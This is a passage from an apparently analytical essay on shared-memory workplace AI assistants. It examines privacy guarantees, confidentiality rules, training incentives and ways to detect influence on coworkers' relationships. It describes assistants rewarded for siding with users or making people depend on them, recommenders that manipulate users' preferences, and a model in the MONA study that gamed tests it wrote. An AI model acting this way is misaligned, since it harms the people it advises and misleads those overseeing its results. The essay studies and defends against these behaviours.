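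The guarantee weakens when a secret appears in several people's chats. If ten colleagues mention Ben's job search, removing those chats can change the probabilities by a factor of e^(10ε), which is about 2.7 when ε is 0.1. The guarantee also weakens with repeated updates. If a company released 33 versions in a week, each with an ε of 0.1, simple addition gives a total of 3.3 for somebody whose chats contributed to every version, although more careful methods give a lower total. Bhatt and colleagues also object that the usual form of the guarantee protects only single records. A company's secrets often appear in many related documents, and protecting all of them would require so much noise that the model would be of little use.

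None of this limits what a model learns from the population as a whole. Suppose a million users prefer replies that take their side. If the company removes Ben's chats, the model will still learn from the other 999,999 users to side with the user, and it will side with Ana when she complains about Ben. With an ε of 0.1, extending the guarantee to cover all million users would give a factor of e^(100,000), which is too large to limit anything.

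Differential privacy is meant to let people learn from a population without learning much about any one member, so allowing harm from general findings isn't a flaw in the method. Dwork and Aaron Roth explain this in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014) with the example of a study showing that smoking causes cancer. The finding may raise a smoker's insurance premiums, but it would have done so whether or not he took part. Similarly, the assistant's habit of encouraging grievances could harm Ana and Ben's relationship even if neither had used it before.

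### Rules for people who hear both sides

Several professions have rules for people who hear confidences from two sides. In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), David Brewer and Michael Nash turned a practice of financial firms into a rule for computers. A consultant who has read one bank's confidential files may also read an oil company's, but not those of a competing bank. A second rule restricts what the consultant may write, so that one bank's information can't reach another through somebody else's files.

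Applied to an assistant, the rule would put Ana's and Ben's confidences about each other on opposite sides of the wall. Once a copy of the assistant had read Ben's, it could no longer advise Ana about him. This would be easier with software than at a bank, because a consultant can't forget a file, while the developer can start a new copy of the assistant that has never seen it. But in a department of twenty, where people may complain about any of their colleagues, walls between all 190 pairs would in effect give everyone a separate memory. The rule makes more sense for a few serious matters, such as a formal complaint or a pay negotiation.

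The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most states have adopted in some form, restrict how lawyers use secrets as well as how they disclose them. A lawyer may not use a client's information to that client's disadvantage without informed consent, even if nobody else learns it. If the assistant had the same duty to Ben, it couldn't use his job search against him when Ana asked about the project. The rule is looser than noninterference, since the assistant could still use what he said in ways that helped him. But someone would have to decide what counts as a disadvantage, and the model would have to apply that judgement while the secret was in its context.

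When a lawyer represents two clients jointly, the official comments on the rules advise telling both at the start that they can't keep secrets from each other on the matter. If one later insists on keeping something important from the other, the lawyer will usually have to withdraw. An assistant that declined to answer only in such cases would alert Ana that Ben was hiding something. To avoid that, it would have to refuse every question about which colleague to choose for a job, whatever anyone had told it. A company could easily adopt that rule, but managers would lose help with some of their harder decisions.

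Couples therapists often see partners separately too. The code of ethics of the American Association for Marriage and Family Therapy forbids them to reveal one partner's confidences to the other without written permission. Many therapists therefore agree on a policy with the couple before they begin. Some keep individual confidences, while others have a "no secrets" policy and ask both partners for permission to bring up in joint sessions anything either says alone.

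A "no secrets" notice would be the easiest of these rules to adopt. Before Ben's first private chat, the assistant would tell him that it may use what he says to advise his colleagues, even if it doesn't repeat it to them. He would probably then say nothing about his job search, which would make the assistant less useful to him. Ana would also know that its advice might draw on other people's chats. The notice wouldn't make the assistant's influence fairer, but nobody would confide in it under a false impression. A couple who dislike a therapist's policy can find another therapist, but Ben's employer chose the assistant for him.

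## Limits on what the system is rewarded and instructed to do

Limits on information can't stop an assistant from siding with Ana against Ben, because it can do that without knowing anything he said. A developer can address this more directly by changing what training rewards, so that the model earns no reward for changing a relationship, and by giving the model rules for how to treat people who are not in the conversation.

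### Rewarding each conversation separately

The simplest change is to train the model only on the reaction to the current conversation. This removes the cross term from the training update, so the model is no longer rewarded for getting Ana and Ben to settle their quarrel through the assistant.

But harm to Ben then does not lower the assistant's score, so in the invented quarrel siding with Ana scores highest, at 0.85, compared with 0.80 for even-handed advice.

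A developer can penalize harm to Ben without waiting for his reaction. A rater, either a person or another model, reads the advice to Ana and deducts points if it is unfair to him. If the deduction for siding with her is 0.10, that reply scores 0.75. Drawing both of them in scores 0.78, and even-handed advice scores highest, at 0.80. What Ben does afterwards doesn't affect the score, so the model is not rewarded for influencing him. However, the rater knows about Ben only from Ana's chat and may miss a slant that he would notice at once.

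Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this kind of scoring on language models in *MONA* (2025). In one task, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program itself. When the researchers trained it on the final result, it learned to write easy tests that its program would pass. When they had the tests rated on their own merits and ignored the program's later success, the model did not learn to do this. The task involved one model and no users, so it supports the method but doesn't show that a rater can judge advice about an absent colleague.

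Making training ignore the future is also harder than it sounds. When Krueger and colleagues ran a longer series of the prisoner's dilemma test, Q-learning mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, even though they had set it to count only the current reward. This happened only from a specially chosen starting point, but a developer might not know which starting points are safe.

### Moving versions between groups of users

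Comparing versions of a model can bring back a long-term incentive that the training of each version leaves out. Krueger and colleagues designed a remedy for this, called context swapping:

1. The developer trains N versions of the system in parallel and sets up N copies of the environment, one for each version.
2. Each version acts once in its copy and collects the reward.
3. Every version moves to the next copy, where it finds whatever the previous version left behind, and acts again.
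4. After a few rounds, the developer compares the versions' scores and copies the best ones. If there are more copies than rounds between comparisons, no version has acted twice in the same copy by then.

In the prisoner's dilemma test, the next version to arrive then receives the later benefit of cooperating, so a version that cooperates helps a competitor.

Swapping worked well in both small tests, except that a population of only ten learners with a comparison after every round still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also kept Q-learning from cooperating most of the time in any run.

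Krueger and colleagues think swapping failed on the simulated news site because the copies diverge, so the best recommendation in one may be wrong in another.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, repeated the experiment and found that swapping made readers' interests change less at first but more later. The constant moves initially slowed learning, but practice with varied readers eventually made the recommendations more accurate, and people in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that each version eventually returns to every copy, so swapping weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

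The method assumes that the copies do not influence each other. That is easy to arrange in a simulation, but colleagues influence each other all the time. Suppose a company treats Ana, Ben and Chloe as three separate environments. On Monday, version 1 advises Ana about Ben. On Tuesday, each version moves to the next person, so version 1 talks to Ben. If its advice to Ana has made Ben easier to please, version 1 benefits, which the rotation was supposed to prevent.

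A company could treat each team as one environment and rotate versions between teams. This would close most of the gap, but not all of it, because people also have partners, friends and customers outside their team. However, if a version never stays with a team for more than a day, the company can't tell whether a month of its advice helps people.

### Penalising the changes a system causes

Developers can also predict how a system will change people and penalize it for changes they have no reason to trust. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) shows how to do this for software that recommends things to read or watch.

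Before any real person uses a new recommender, researchers can forecast how it would change users' preferences. They use records of what users saw and chose to train a model that infers a user's current preferences and predicts the next choice. The software then lets the new recommender make recommendations to the model, adds the predicted choice to the user's history, and repeats the process.

The developer then needs a set of changes to regard as safe. Carroll and colleagues use two rough baselines: the preferences people start with, and those they would develop if the recommendations were random. They call the second kind "natural" because no recommender is steering it. The new recommender π is trained to maximise

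E[ r(u_t, π) + ν₁ r(u_0, π) + ν₂ r(u_t^rnd, π) ]

summed over time. Here r(u, π) is how much the items that users choose under π would appeal to someone with preferences u. The preferences are the current ones (u_t), the initial ones (u_0) and the natural ones (u_t^rnd), and ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. A recommender therefore scores well only if people choose things that would also have appealed to them before they met it, or if it had left them alone.

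Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably and were easier to please, so a recommender could gain by changing users' tastes. The table compares recommenders that consider only the next choice with ones that plan ahead.

| Recommender | Appeal to current preferences | Appeal to initial preferences | Appeal to natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
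| Next choice only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Next choice only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the recommender that planned ahead pleased its users most, but only after changing them so much that their earlier selves would have disliked what they chose. The penalty largely prevented this. The penalised recommenders achieved a higher sum partly because they were trained on it.

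The penalty also made the recommendations 30% less appealing to users' current preferences. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company that earns money from engagement probably wouldn't. Their results are also evidence against relying on per-conversation rewards alone, because the recommender that considered only the next choice still pushed users' tastes in the same direction, though less strongly.

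Those figures come from training with full knowledge of how the simulated users change. When the researchers relied on their learned model instead, the penalised recommender still did far better than the unpenalised one, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36. But the model estimated the unpenalised one's sum at 7.17, more than twice its true value, so a developer relying on these estimates would have ranked the two correctly but badly underestimated the harm.

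The equivalent for an assistant would be to subtract from its reward a penalty such as λ(w − w_base)², where w is the strength of the tie between Ana and Ben, w_base is a baseline and λ sets the size of the penalty. Unlike Chitra and Musco's penalty on concentrated contacts, this one requires an estimate of how strong the tie would otherwise have been, and none of the obvious baselines is quite right.

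Penalizing an assistant for changing the strength of the tie between two users requires a baseline to measure the change against. The easiest baseline is the tie's strength at the start. But if a quarrel has already lowered it to 0.4, the assistant would lose as many points for helping to raise it to 0.6 as for letting it fall to 0.2. Random recommendations can serve as a baseline for a system that recommends articles, but random advice can't do the same for an assistant, because bad advice about a colleague can do harm that a random article wouldn't. A better baseline would be the tie's strength if nobody used an assistant, but that is hard to observe once everybody at work uses one.

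The most practical baseline is probably how relationships between users develop when each person's assistant has a memory limited to that person. A company could estimate this by randomly giving some teams a shared memory and others separate ones. The difference between the groups would show the effect of cross-user memory, but using this baseline would mean accepting whatever harm ordinary assistants already do by flattering people.

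All these baselines would penalise the assistant for helping two people who want to repair a friendship. Penalising it only when a tie weakens would avoid that, but a weaker tie is sometimes better. If Ana bullies Ben, for example, good advice may lead him to keep his distance. The penalty would therefore need an exception for changes that people have asked for, and someone would have to decide whether a request from Ben alone is enough.

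### Counting only the permitted effects

Farquhar and colleagues use causal diagrams to try to remove the model's incentive to strengthen or weaken a relationship between users. This avoids having to decide how strong the relationship should be.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, showed how to read a system's possible incentives from such a diagram. Arrows run from causes to effects. A system can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward. The assistant's advice to Ana about the launch has at least two such chains:

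advice to Ana → quality of her plan → ratings

advice to Ana → tie between Ana and Ben → ratings

If the developer trains on the ratings, the model can learn to raise them through either chain. Farquhar and colleagues would count only the first. They call something "delicate" if it is hard to specify what it should be and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. Their example is a person's political beliefs, but the description also suits a relationship well. Nobody at the company could specify how close Ana and Ben ought to be.

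To leave out the second chain, the developer picks a default action ā and estimates Z_ā, the state of the tie if the assistant took that action. The score of any other action a is then the reward R it would bring if the tie were still in that state:

score(a) = E[ R(a, Z_ā) ]

If a better plan would also bring Ana and Ben closer, the calculation leaves that out too.

In the invented quarrel, we assume that even-handed advice is the default and that the advice to Ana affects Ben's rating only through their relationship. If that relationship is held fixed, his rating stays at 0.80 whatever the assistant tells her.

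| Assistant's approach | Ordinary total | Total with the tie held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gives even-handed advice | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Sides with Ana | 1.55 | 1.65 |
| Draws both into settling the quarrel through the assistant | 1.68 | 1.58 |

Drawing them in no longer increases the system's reward. But siding with Ana now scores highest, as it does when the developer rewards each conversation separately, because the calculation leaves out both damage to the relationship and any gain from exploiting it.

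One advantage of the method over per-conversation rewards is that it counts later benefits if they arrive by a permitted route. If Ana's new plan gives Ben a realistic deadline and he is happier with his work a month later, the assistant gets credit for that.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if the delicate thing is also "stable", meaning that a system with no incentive to influence it is unlikely to harm it by accident. They consider stability hard to prove, and the evidence on relationships isn't reassuring. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were less willing to repair a relationship after talking to an approving AI than after talking to a disapproving one, even though the AI had no incentive to cause this.

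In one of their tests, a simulated agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person blocks it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person. An agent trained with the person's position held fixed takes the long path.

The researchers then made the agent act at random 10% of the time. It sometimes pushed the person in by accident, and when it did, it took the short path. The agent had no incentive to create this opportunity but would use it if it arose. An assistant trained this way would have no reason to start a quarrel between Ana and Ben, but if they were already quarrelling, it could still take advantage of that.

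They also tried the method on the simulated news site, treating readers' interests as delicate but leaving the software free to win loyal readers with good recommendations. Three versions of the calculation slowed the drift in interests, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Interests still drifted, and even random recommendations caused some drift, so the simulated readers were not stable in the required sense.

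To apply this to Ana and Ben, a developer would need to estimate how their relationship would have developed under the default advice. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments alone generally can't provide such an estimate when effects unfold over several steps. The developer would need a good simulation or strong assumptions, and two particular colleagues are far harder to simulate than people clicking on articles.

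*MONA* tested the related idea of short-sighted rewards on language models, but the experiments described here with context swapping, preference penalties and path-specific objectives all used small simulations. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which deals with long-running personal AI agents, criticises causal diagrams for only describing the incentives a system already has. The paper instead specifies incentives to add while the agent is running and measures whether its behaviour changes. An incentive or rule of conduct has no effect if it plays no part in the agent's decisions, however well it is described.

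### Rules about people who are absent

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long descriptions of how their models should behave. Anthropic also uses its description, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in training. It distinguishes between Claude's principals and other people whose interests Claude should consider. The principals are Anthropic, the "operators" that build products with Claude, and users. Claude generally trusts them in that order. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing that side's interests.

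In Ana's chat, Ben is a third party to whom Claude owes consideration, but in his own chat he is the user Claude works for. Ana and Ben are both users, so the order of trust can't settle a conflict between them.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also ranks instructions in a "chain of command" that puts OpenAI above developers and developers above users. The ranking determines what the system should do when Ana asks for something her employer has ruled out, but not when she and Ben want different things. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026. The main changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern teenagers, false premises and being clear about what the model can do, not conflicts between users.

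Still, Anthropic's document could support several rules for a shared assistant. One is to be fair to people who can't answer for themselves. If Ana complains that Ben is undermining her, the assistant can point out that it has heard only her side, or suggest an innocent explanation for what he did. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to avoid creating false impressions, even through selective emphasis or technically true statements.

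They also suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the best reply for all of them. Among 1,000 people who complain about being undermined, many will be right, some will have misunderstood, and a few will be doing the undermining themselves. An assistant that believed all of them would treat many absent colleagues unfairly.

Another sensible rule is not to steer relationships unless someone asks. The constitution sets a higher standard for what Claude does unasked than for what it does on instruction. The assistant can discuss moving Ben off Ana's project if she wants help with that, but if she only wants an agenda for a planning meeting, it shouldn't quietly leave him off the list of participants to keep the peace. This rule covers the clearest cases, but much of the assistant's influence comes from how it words advice that people did ask for.

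A rule about disclosure is harder to write. Askell and colleagues give Claude a test for manipulation, which is that it should be suspicious of its own influence if it would be uncomfortable telling the person about it, or if the person would be upset to find out. Suppose the assistant recommends Chloe to Ana for the two-year project because Ben has confided that he is looking for another job. Ana would probably be glad of the advice. Ben would be upset, but the second part of the test doesn't cover him because he isn't the one being influenced. The first part might still apply, since the assistant couldn't tell Ana its reason without betraying Ben's confidence.

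The assistant also could not add a note that the advice draws on a colleague's private remarks, because in a team of three, Ana would quickly work out whose. To prevent this, it would have to attach the same note to all its advice about colleagues.

Referring people back to each other is much easier, because asking "Have you told Ben this?" takes one line and reveals nothing. Askell and colleagues describe fostering isolation as corrosive and encouraging genuine connection as a form of care. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, it should show that it cares about the person having other sources of support. The 2025 *Model Spec* has a section on respecting real-world ties with a similar purpose. The rule needs exceptions, because the system shouldn't repeatedly tell someone who is afraid of a colleague to talk to him.

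Written rules help only if training supports them. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always behave as they describe. If a developer rewards users' approval heavily enough, a rule about fairness to Ben can lose its influence, as OpenAI's primary reward signal did in the GPT-4o update. When Williams and colleagues filtered out the most obvious harmful replies, their model sometimes learned to give subtler harmful ones.

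### Whose interests should count

Even an assistant that followed all these rules would need a way to weigh people's interests. Suppose Ben asks whether he should request a move to Chloe's team. The table rates how good each outcome would be for the people involved and for their employer, using invented numbers from 0 to 10.

| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben stays with Ana | 8 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
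| Ben moves to Chloe | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Ben divides his time | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

If the assistant serves only the person asking, it should encourage Ben to move. If it adds up the three colleagues' interests, moving also scores highest, with 18 points against 17 for dividing his time and 16 for staying. If it tries to protect whoever does worst, it should encourage him to divide his time, which gives everyone at least 5 points. The employer would prefer him to stay. More knowledge about Ana, Ben and Chloe would make these scores more accurate but wouldn't settle which rule the assistant should use.

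The assistant has good reason to be loyal to whoever is asking. People speak openly to an adviser only if they believe it is on their side, and Ben is entitled to advice about his own career. But when Ana asks an hour later how to keep him, the same loyalty requires the assistant to work against the advice it just gave Ben.

Counting the whole group's interests avoids that contradiction, but then Ben thinks he is getting advice while the assistant is looking for the best arrangement for three people. He might accept this from a manager, whose job it is, but he would want to know about it first.

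The employer pays for the assistant and has a legitimate say in which employees work together, but it has a much weaker claim to decide whether they trust each other. Under Anthropic's constitution, an operator may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against their basic interests. By that standard, an employer could tell the assistant not to discuss salaries, but could not have it mislead Ben to stop him from comparing his pay with Chloe's.

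Providers' own interests are more contentious. The legal scholar Yuval Shany praises Claude's constitution for its openness but reads it as generally putting Anthropic's interests ahead of those of users and operators, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. That is a fair description of the sections on oversight, where Anthropic's official decisions have the final say. Claude should also take care to avoid legal or reputational damage to the company. Beyond that, Askell and colleagues say they don't want Claude to favour Anthropic's interests when it decides how to help people.

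The commercial interest most relevant to Ana and Ben is in keeping them as customers. Under Claude's constitution, Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. But people outside Anthropic can't see how much weight training gives to this principle compared with users' ratings. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company wants AI that more people can "understand, and help shape". To do that, people would need to know roughly what the models are rewarded for as well as what the rules are.

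### Letting a group choose a social aim

A complete ban on assistants influencing relationships isn't really possible, since any advice to Ana about Ben can affect how they get along. It would also rule out much that people want. A team might reasonably ask its assistant to help its members cooperate, for instance by introducing people who are working on the same problem or by detecting when two of them have misunderstood each other. The Habermas Machine was similarly designed to find statements that a whole group could accept.

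An openly chosen aim also has an advantage over no aim, because people can argue about it and change it if it works badly. If nobody decides what the assistant should do about relationships, its training still gives it habits that affect them, such as siding with whoever is asking.

The main danger is that "cooperation" comes to mean agreement. A manager may count it as a success when Ben stops objecting to the schedule, even if he was right. Employees may also find it hard to refuse an aim that their employer has chosen. At a minimum, everyone should know what the aim is and be able to opt out without their manager finding out.

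How the developer pursues the aim also matters. A reward for closer ties would need a measure of closeness, and Facebook's experience with "meaningful social interactions" shows how badly such a measure can go wrong. An instruction to take specific, visible actions is safer. For example, the assistant could send Ana and Ben one message suggesting that they go over the schedule together. It would be trying to change their relationship, but both would know about it and either could refuse.

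## How influence on relationships could be detected

If the assistant openly suggests that Ana and Ben go over the schedule together, both can see what it is doing. Its advice in their private chats is much harder to check. Suppose that after a quarrel it tells Ana to give Ben some time, and tells Ben to wait until Ana raises the matter. Anyone reading only one of the chats would find the advice sensible, but the two replies together may keep Ana and Ben from talking for weeks.

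### Why reading one conversation at a time is not enough

Suppose a company's reviewers read thousands of chats about quarrels between colleagues and find that the assistant advises waiting in 40% of them, whichever side is asking. If its advice to one person is independent of its advice to the other, it tells both to wait in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of quarrels. But the reviewers would see the same mix of chats if it told both people to wait in 40% of quarrels, or if it never told both to wait. Reading more chats wouldn't help them distinguish these cases unless they compared the two chats from each quarrel.

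Providers have faced a similar problem with misuse. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic found a network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. No single conversation showed the coordination. With influence on relationships, the pattern would come from the assistant rather than from coordination among users.

### Rerunning a request without the other person's memory

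The with-and-without comparison that Yang and colleagues used to find contamination can also reveal influence, but their three runs per pair are too few to judge a single request. Suppose an experimenter asks whom Ana should put on the two-year project, three times with Ben's memory and three times without it. The system recommends Chloe every time with Ben's memory and never without it. Even if the memory made no difference, three recommendations of Chloe among six answers would all come from the same group of runs one time in ten.

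With 200 answers on each side, the result is much clearer. If the assistant recommends Chloe 90 times without Ben's memory and 120 times with it, the difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 25. Reliably detecting a 5-point difference would take roughly 1,600 answers on each side. A company can afford this because software can generate the answers without involving Ana or Ben.

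Influence on tone takes more work to measure. Raters who don't know which answers drew on Ben's memory can score how much each answer blames him, or whether it suggests talking to him. The experimenter should choose what to score beforehand, because with twenty measures, one will on average pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

Removing Ben's entries can also change the answer for reasons unrelated to what they say, because the context gets shorter and the search may fill the gap with other entries. A second comparison that replaces Ben's entries with equally long notes on an unrelated subject helps to rule this out. The experimenter should also rebuild both contexts from scratch, because some systems save and reuse a model's intermediate calculations. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes a case in which this reuse led to different decisions than recalculating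 from the same visible text.

A reliable difference proves that, for this request and this version of the model, Ben's private remarks changed what Ana was likely to hear. That is a breach of noninterference. The change may have helped them both, so the difference does not prove harm. It also does not prove that the assistant was pursuing an aim, that Ana took the advice, or that anything changed between her and Ben.

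Finding no difference also doesn't rule out influence. Both runs use the same weights, so the comparison can't detect anything the model learned from Ben's chats in training. Both also use Ana's own history, which may contain earlier advice that Ben's remarks had already influenced. To detect that, the experimenter would have to replay the whole period, starting before Ben's first remark, and simulate Ana's replies, because she might have responded differently to different advice.

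### Swapping the two people

An assistant that sides with whoever is asking could pass the rerun test, because it needs no memory of Ben to take the asker's side. Swapping the two people's names and roles can reveal this bias.

Take a dispute in which one person set a schedule and the other missed a deadline. The experimenter writes four versions, varying which of them is Ana and which of them asks for advice. Raters then score how far each answer leans toward the person who set the schedule, from −1 (entirely against) to 1 (entirely in favour). These scores are invented:

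| Who set the schedule | Who asks | Lean toward the person who set it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ana | 0.6 |
| Ana | Ben | 0.0 |
| Ben | Ben | 0.4 |
| Ben | Ana | −0.2 |

The four answers average 0.2, which reflects the facts of the dispute and may be entirely fair. They average 0.5 when the person who set the schedule asks and −0.1 when the other person asks, so asking shifts the answer 0.3 from the overall average in the asker's favor. They also average 0.3 when Ana set the schedule but only 0.1 when Ben did, which is a further shift of 0.1 in Ana's favor.

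That last advantage could come from something in the shared memory or from associations the model has with the two names. Repeating the test with an empty memory would separate these explanations. If the memory is kept, the experimenter also has to swap the names in the stored entries, or the story will contradict them.

Swapping names is most useful for detecting biases too small for either person to notice, like the one in the agenda example. A developer could, in one afternoon, simulate thousands of meetings and repeat them with the names swapped.

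Equal treatment is a limited standard, though. If Ana is Ben's manager, the right advice for her may differ from the right advice for him, and the scores don't show how much difference is justified. Equal treatment can also be harmful, since an assistant that told both of them to keep their distance would show no bias.

### Trials that assign whole teams

Reruns and swaps test what the assistant writes. To find out whether the assistant changes relationships, a company has to compare people who use different versions of it.

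Companies usually measure the effect of a change to a product with an A/B test, which gives a random half of users the new version. Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2013), in *Graph Cluster Randomization*, explain why this fails for products whose users interact. The test assumes that each person responds only to their own version. That assumption is false if Ana's version also affects Ben, which statisticians call interference between units.

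Suppose two teammates send each other ten direct messages a week if neither has the new version, nine if one has it and eight if both do. Giving it to everyone reduces each pair's messages by two a week. In an ordinary A/B test, about half of each person's teammates have the new version. People who have it average 8.5 messages per pair, and people who don't average 9.5, so the test measures only half the true effect. If Ana has the new version and Ben doesn't, comparing how many messages each exchanged with the other can't reveal an effect, because both counts cover the same messages.

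The quantity the company wants is

τ = (1/n) Σ_i [Y_i(all) − Y_i(none)]

where n is the number of users, Y_i(all) is user i's outcome if everyone has the new version, and Y_i(none) is the outcome if nobody does. No one can observe both situations at once. Ugander and colleagues therefore look for users who are "network exposed", meaning that they respond as they would if everyone had the same version. One strict condition is that a user and all of that user's contacts have it.

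Few people meet that condition if the company tosses a coin for each user. In a team of ten, the chance that Ana and all nine teammates get the new version is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Among 10,000 users in such teams, about ten would be fully exposed to the new version and about ten to the old one. If the company instead tosses one coin per team, every user is fully exposed to one version, as long as teams don't affect each other.

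Real networks rarely divide neatly into separate groups. Graph cluster randomisation groups people who are closely connected and randomly assigns each group to one version of the system. People with contacts in several groups are less likely to share a version with all their contacts, so the analysis gives more weight to those who do, to make up for those it leaves out. Ugander and colleagues prove that assigning people individually can make the variance of the estimate grow exponentially with the number of contacts per person. With well-chosen groups, the variance grows only linearly, provided that the number of people within reach of each person doesn't grow too fast with each further step through the network.

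An experimenter can also relax the condition and count people as exposed if, say, 80% of their contacts have the same version. That keeps more users in the analysis but biases the result if the other 20% matter.

### What whole-team assignment costs in precision

People on the same team tend to have similar outcomes, perhaps because they share a manager or a deadline, so ten teammates provide less information than ten strangers. If each person's outcome has variance σ² and any two teammates' outcomes have correlation ρ, the average for a team of m people has variance

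(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of users by it gives the number of independent users that would provide the same precision. For a trial with 10,000 users:

| Team size | Correlation within teams | Design effect | Equivalent independent users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.45 | about 6,900 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2.8 | about 3,570 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 4.8 | about 2,080 |
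| 50 | 0.2 | 10.8 | about 930 |

If 20% of users normally report that a working relationship has got worse, a trial with 10,000 independent users, half on each version, would usually detect a change of about 2.2 percentage points. If the users were instead in teams of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 within each team, the change would have to be about 3.8 points. The company would have to enrol 28,000 people in 2,800 teams to recover the lost precision.

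Adding teams to a trial improves its precision more than adding the same number of people to existing teams. If the correlation within teams is 0.2, a trial with 1,000 teams can't be more precise than one with 1,000/0.2 = 5,000 independent users, however large the teams are. A company with a few dozen business customers therefore can't learn much from such a trial, though a large provider can.

Whole-team assignment also can't show what happens to Ben when only Ana's assistant changes. Measuring that requires some teams whose members use different versions. *Heterogeneous Treatment and Spillover Effects under Clustered Network Interference* (2020) considers designs in which people have links only within their own group and members of the same group receive different treatments. A company could switch everyone on some teams, no one on others and half the members of the rest.

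### What to measure

Most product tests measure individuals, for example how often a user returns or how they rate a reply. To detect influence on relationships, a trial needs to measure outcomes for pairs and groups.

One measure is the share of contact that is direct. Suppose Ana and Ben used to exchange 20 messages a week directly and five through the assistant, and now exchange 12 directly and 28 through it. The direct share has fallen from 80% to 30%, but the change would look like success on a measure like Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" because total contact has risen from 25 messages to 40.

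A company can easily count the introductions its assistant makes. It should also count the times the assistant uses one employee's solution to help another without suggesting that they talk. Comparing these counts across a department would show whether the assistant sends everyone to the same few people and leaves others out.

A trial can also track ties that end. It might count a tie as ended when two coworkers who used to talk every week have had no direct contact for 60 days, though both still work at the same organization. Such endings are not always bad, and they are uncommon, so a trial needs many teams to use this measure.

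Researchers should ask the people concerned whether they approve of what the assistant did. They could tell both members of a pair what it had done and ask each separately. They would need both answers from each pair, because if 80% of people on each side approve, the share of pairs in which both approve could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. But if Ben's private remark had changed the advice Ana got, telling her so would betray Ben. Researchers could ask only volunteers who had agreed to this in advance, but volunteers may mind less than their colleagues do.

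I would add a test without the assistant: for a randomly chosen week, it stops carrying messages between teammates.

If Ana and Ben then talk to each other as easily as before, they were using it for convenience, but if they mostly stop talking, they had come to depend on it. Researchers should also keep measuring after a trial ends, because changes in relationships can outlast the software that caused them, as changes in which accounts people followed on X did.

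### Confounds, and the cost of measuring relationships

Random assignment removes the most obvious confound, that people who are already quarrelling ask for more advice about each other, but others remain. If Ana and Ben start talking in the corridor instead of by message, the software can't count those conversations, and direct contact will seem to fall. If people leave the company because of a bad relationship, the average relationship will seem to improve even if none did. A monthly survey asking Ana how she gets on with Ben may itself change how she thinks about him. A new feature can also change behaviour for a few weeks just because it is new.

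Measuring relationships also creates a record that many people would not want kept. A manager planning a reorganisation would be interested in a table of who talks to whom, who has stopped, and who disapproves.

Publishing only averages reduces this risk considerably. Suppose 500 teams each contribute one number between 0 and 1, the share of the team's contact that is direct. Changing one team's number changes the average by at most 1/500, or 0.002. Differential privacy with an ε of 1 then requires random noise of about 0.003. If the shares vary between teams with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average is already uncertain by about 0.009, so the noise hardly matters. For a report on a single team, the same guarantee would require noise of about 1.4, so a number between 0 and 1 would be meaningless. Researchers can therefore protect every team in a large trial, but an employer can't get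 a useful report on Ana's team with the same protection.

### Aggregate analysis of real conversations

Clio, the tool that found the spam network, does something similar with text. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The software groups similar summaries and discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. A model then gives each remaining group a title and description, and another check removes any groups that still contain private information. In a test on 19,476 synthetic chats, Clio assigned 94% to the right category. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

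Clio could estimate how often people ask Claude about a colleague and how often Claude advises them to wait. It couldn't show whether both people in a quarrel got that advice, because it groups conversations by what they have in common and doesn't link one person's conversations to the other's. Tamkin and colleagues also treat information about a small group, such as a 15-person business, as private. Their published analysis excludes business customers, who are the most likely to share an assistant.

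A version for relationships would have to first match the two people's chats, label each pair, for example as "both told to wait", and count the labels over thousands of pairs. Nobody would need to read the chats, but the software would have to identify who is quarrelling with whom.

Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights and lets outside researchers use it in a limited way. The company's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three groups designed their own studies and analysed the results, while Anthropic collected the data. Groups at Stanford and Oxford each received results from about 250,000 Claude conversations, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, received results from about 250,000 coding sessions. METR could compare use before and after the release of a new model because its sample covered both periods. According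 to Anthropic, the pilot again left out Team, Enterprise and API customers.

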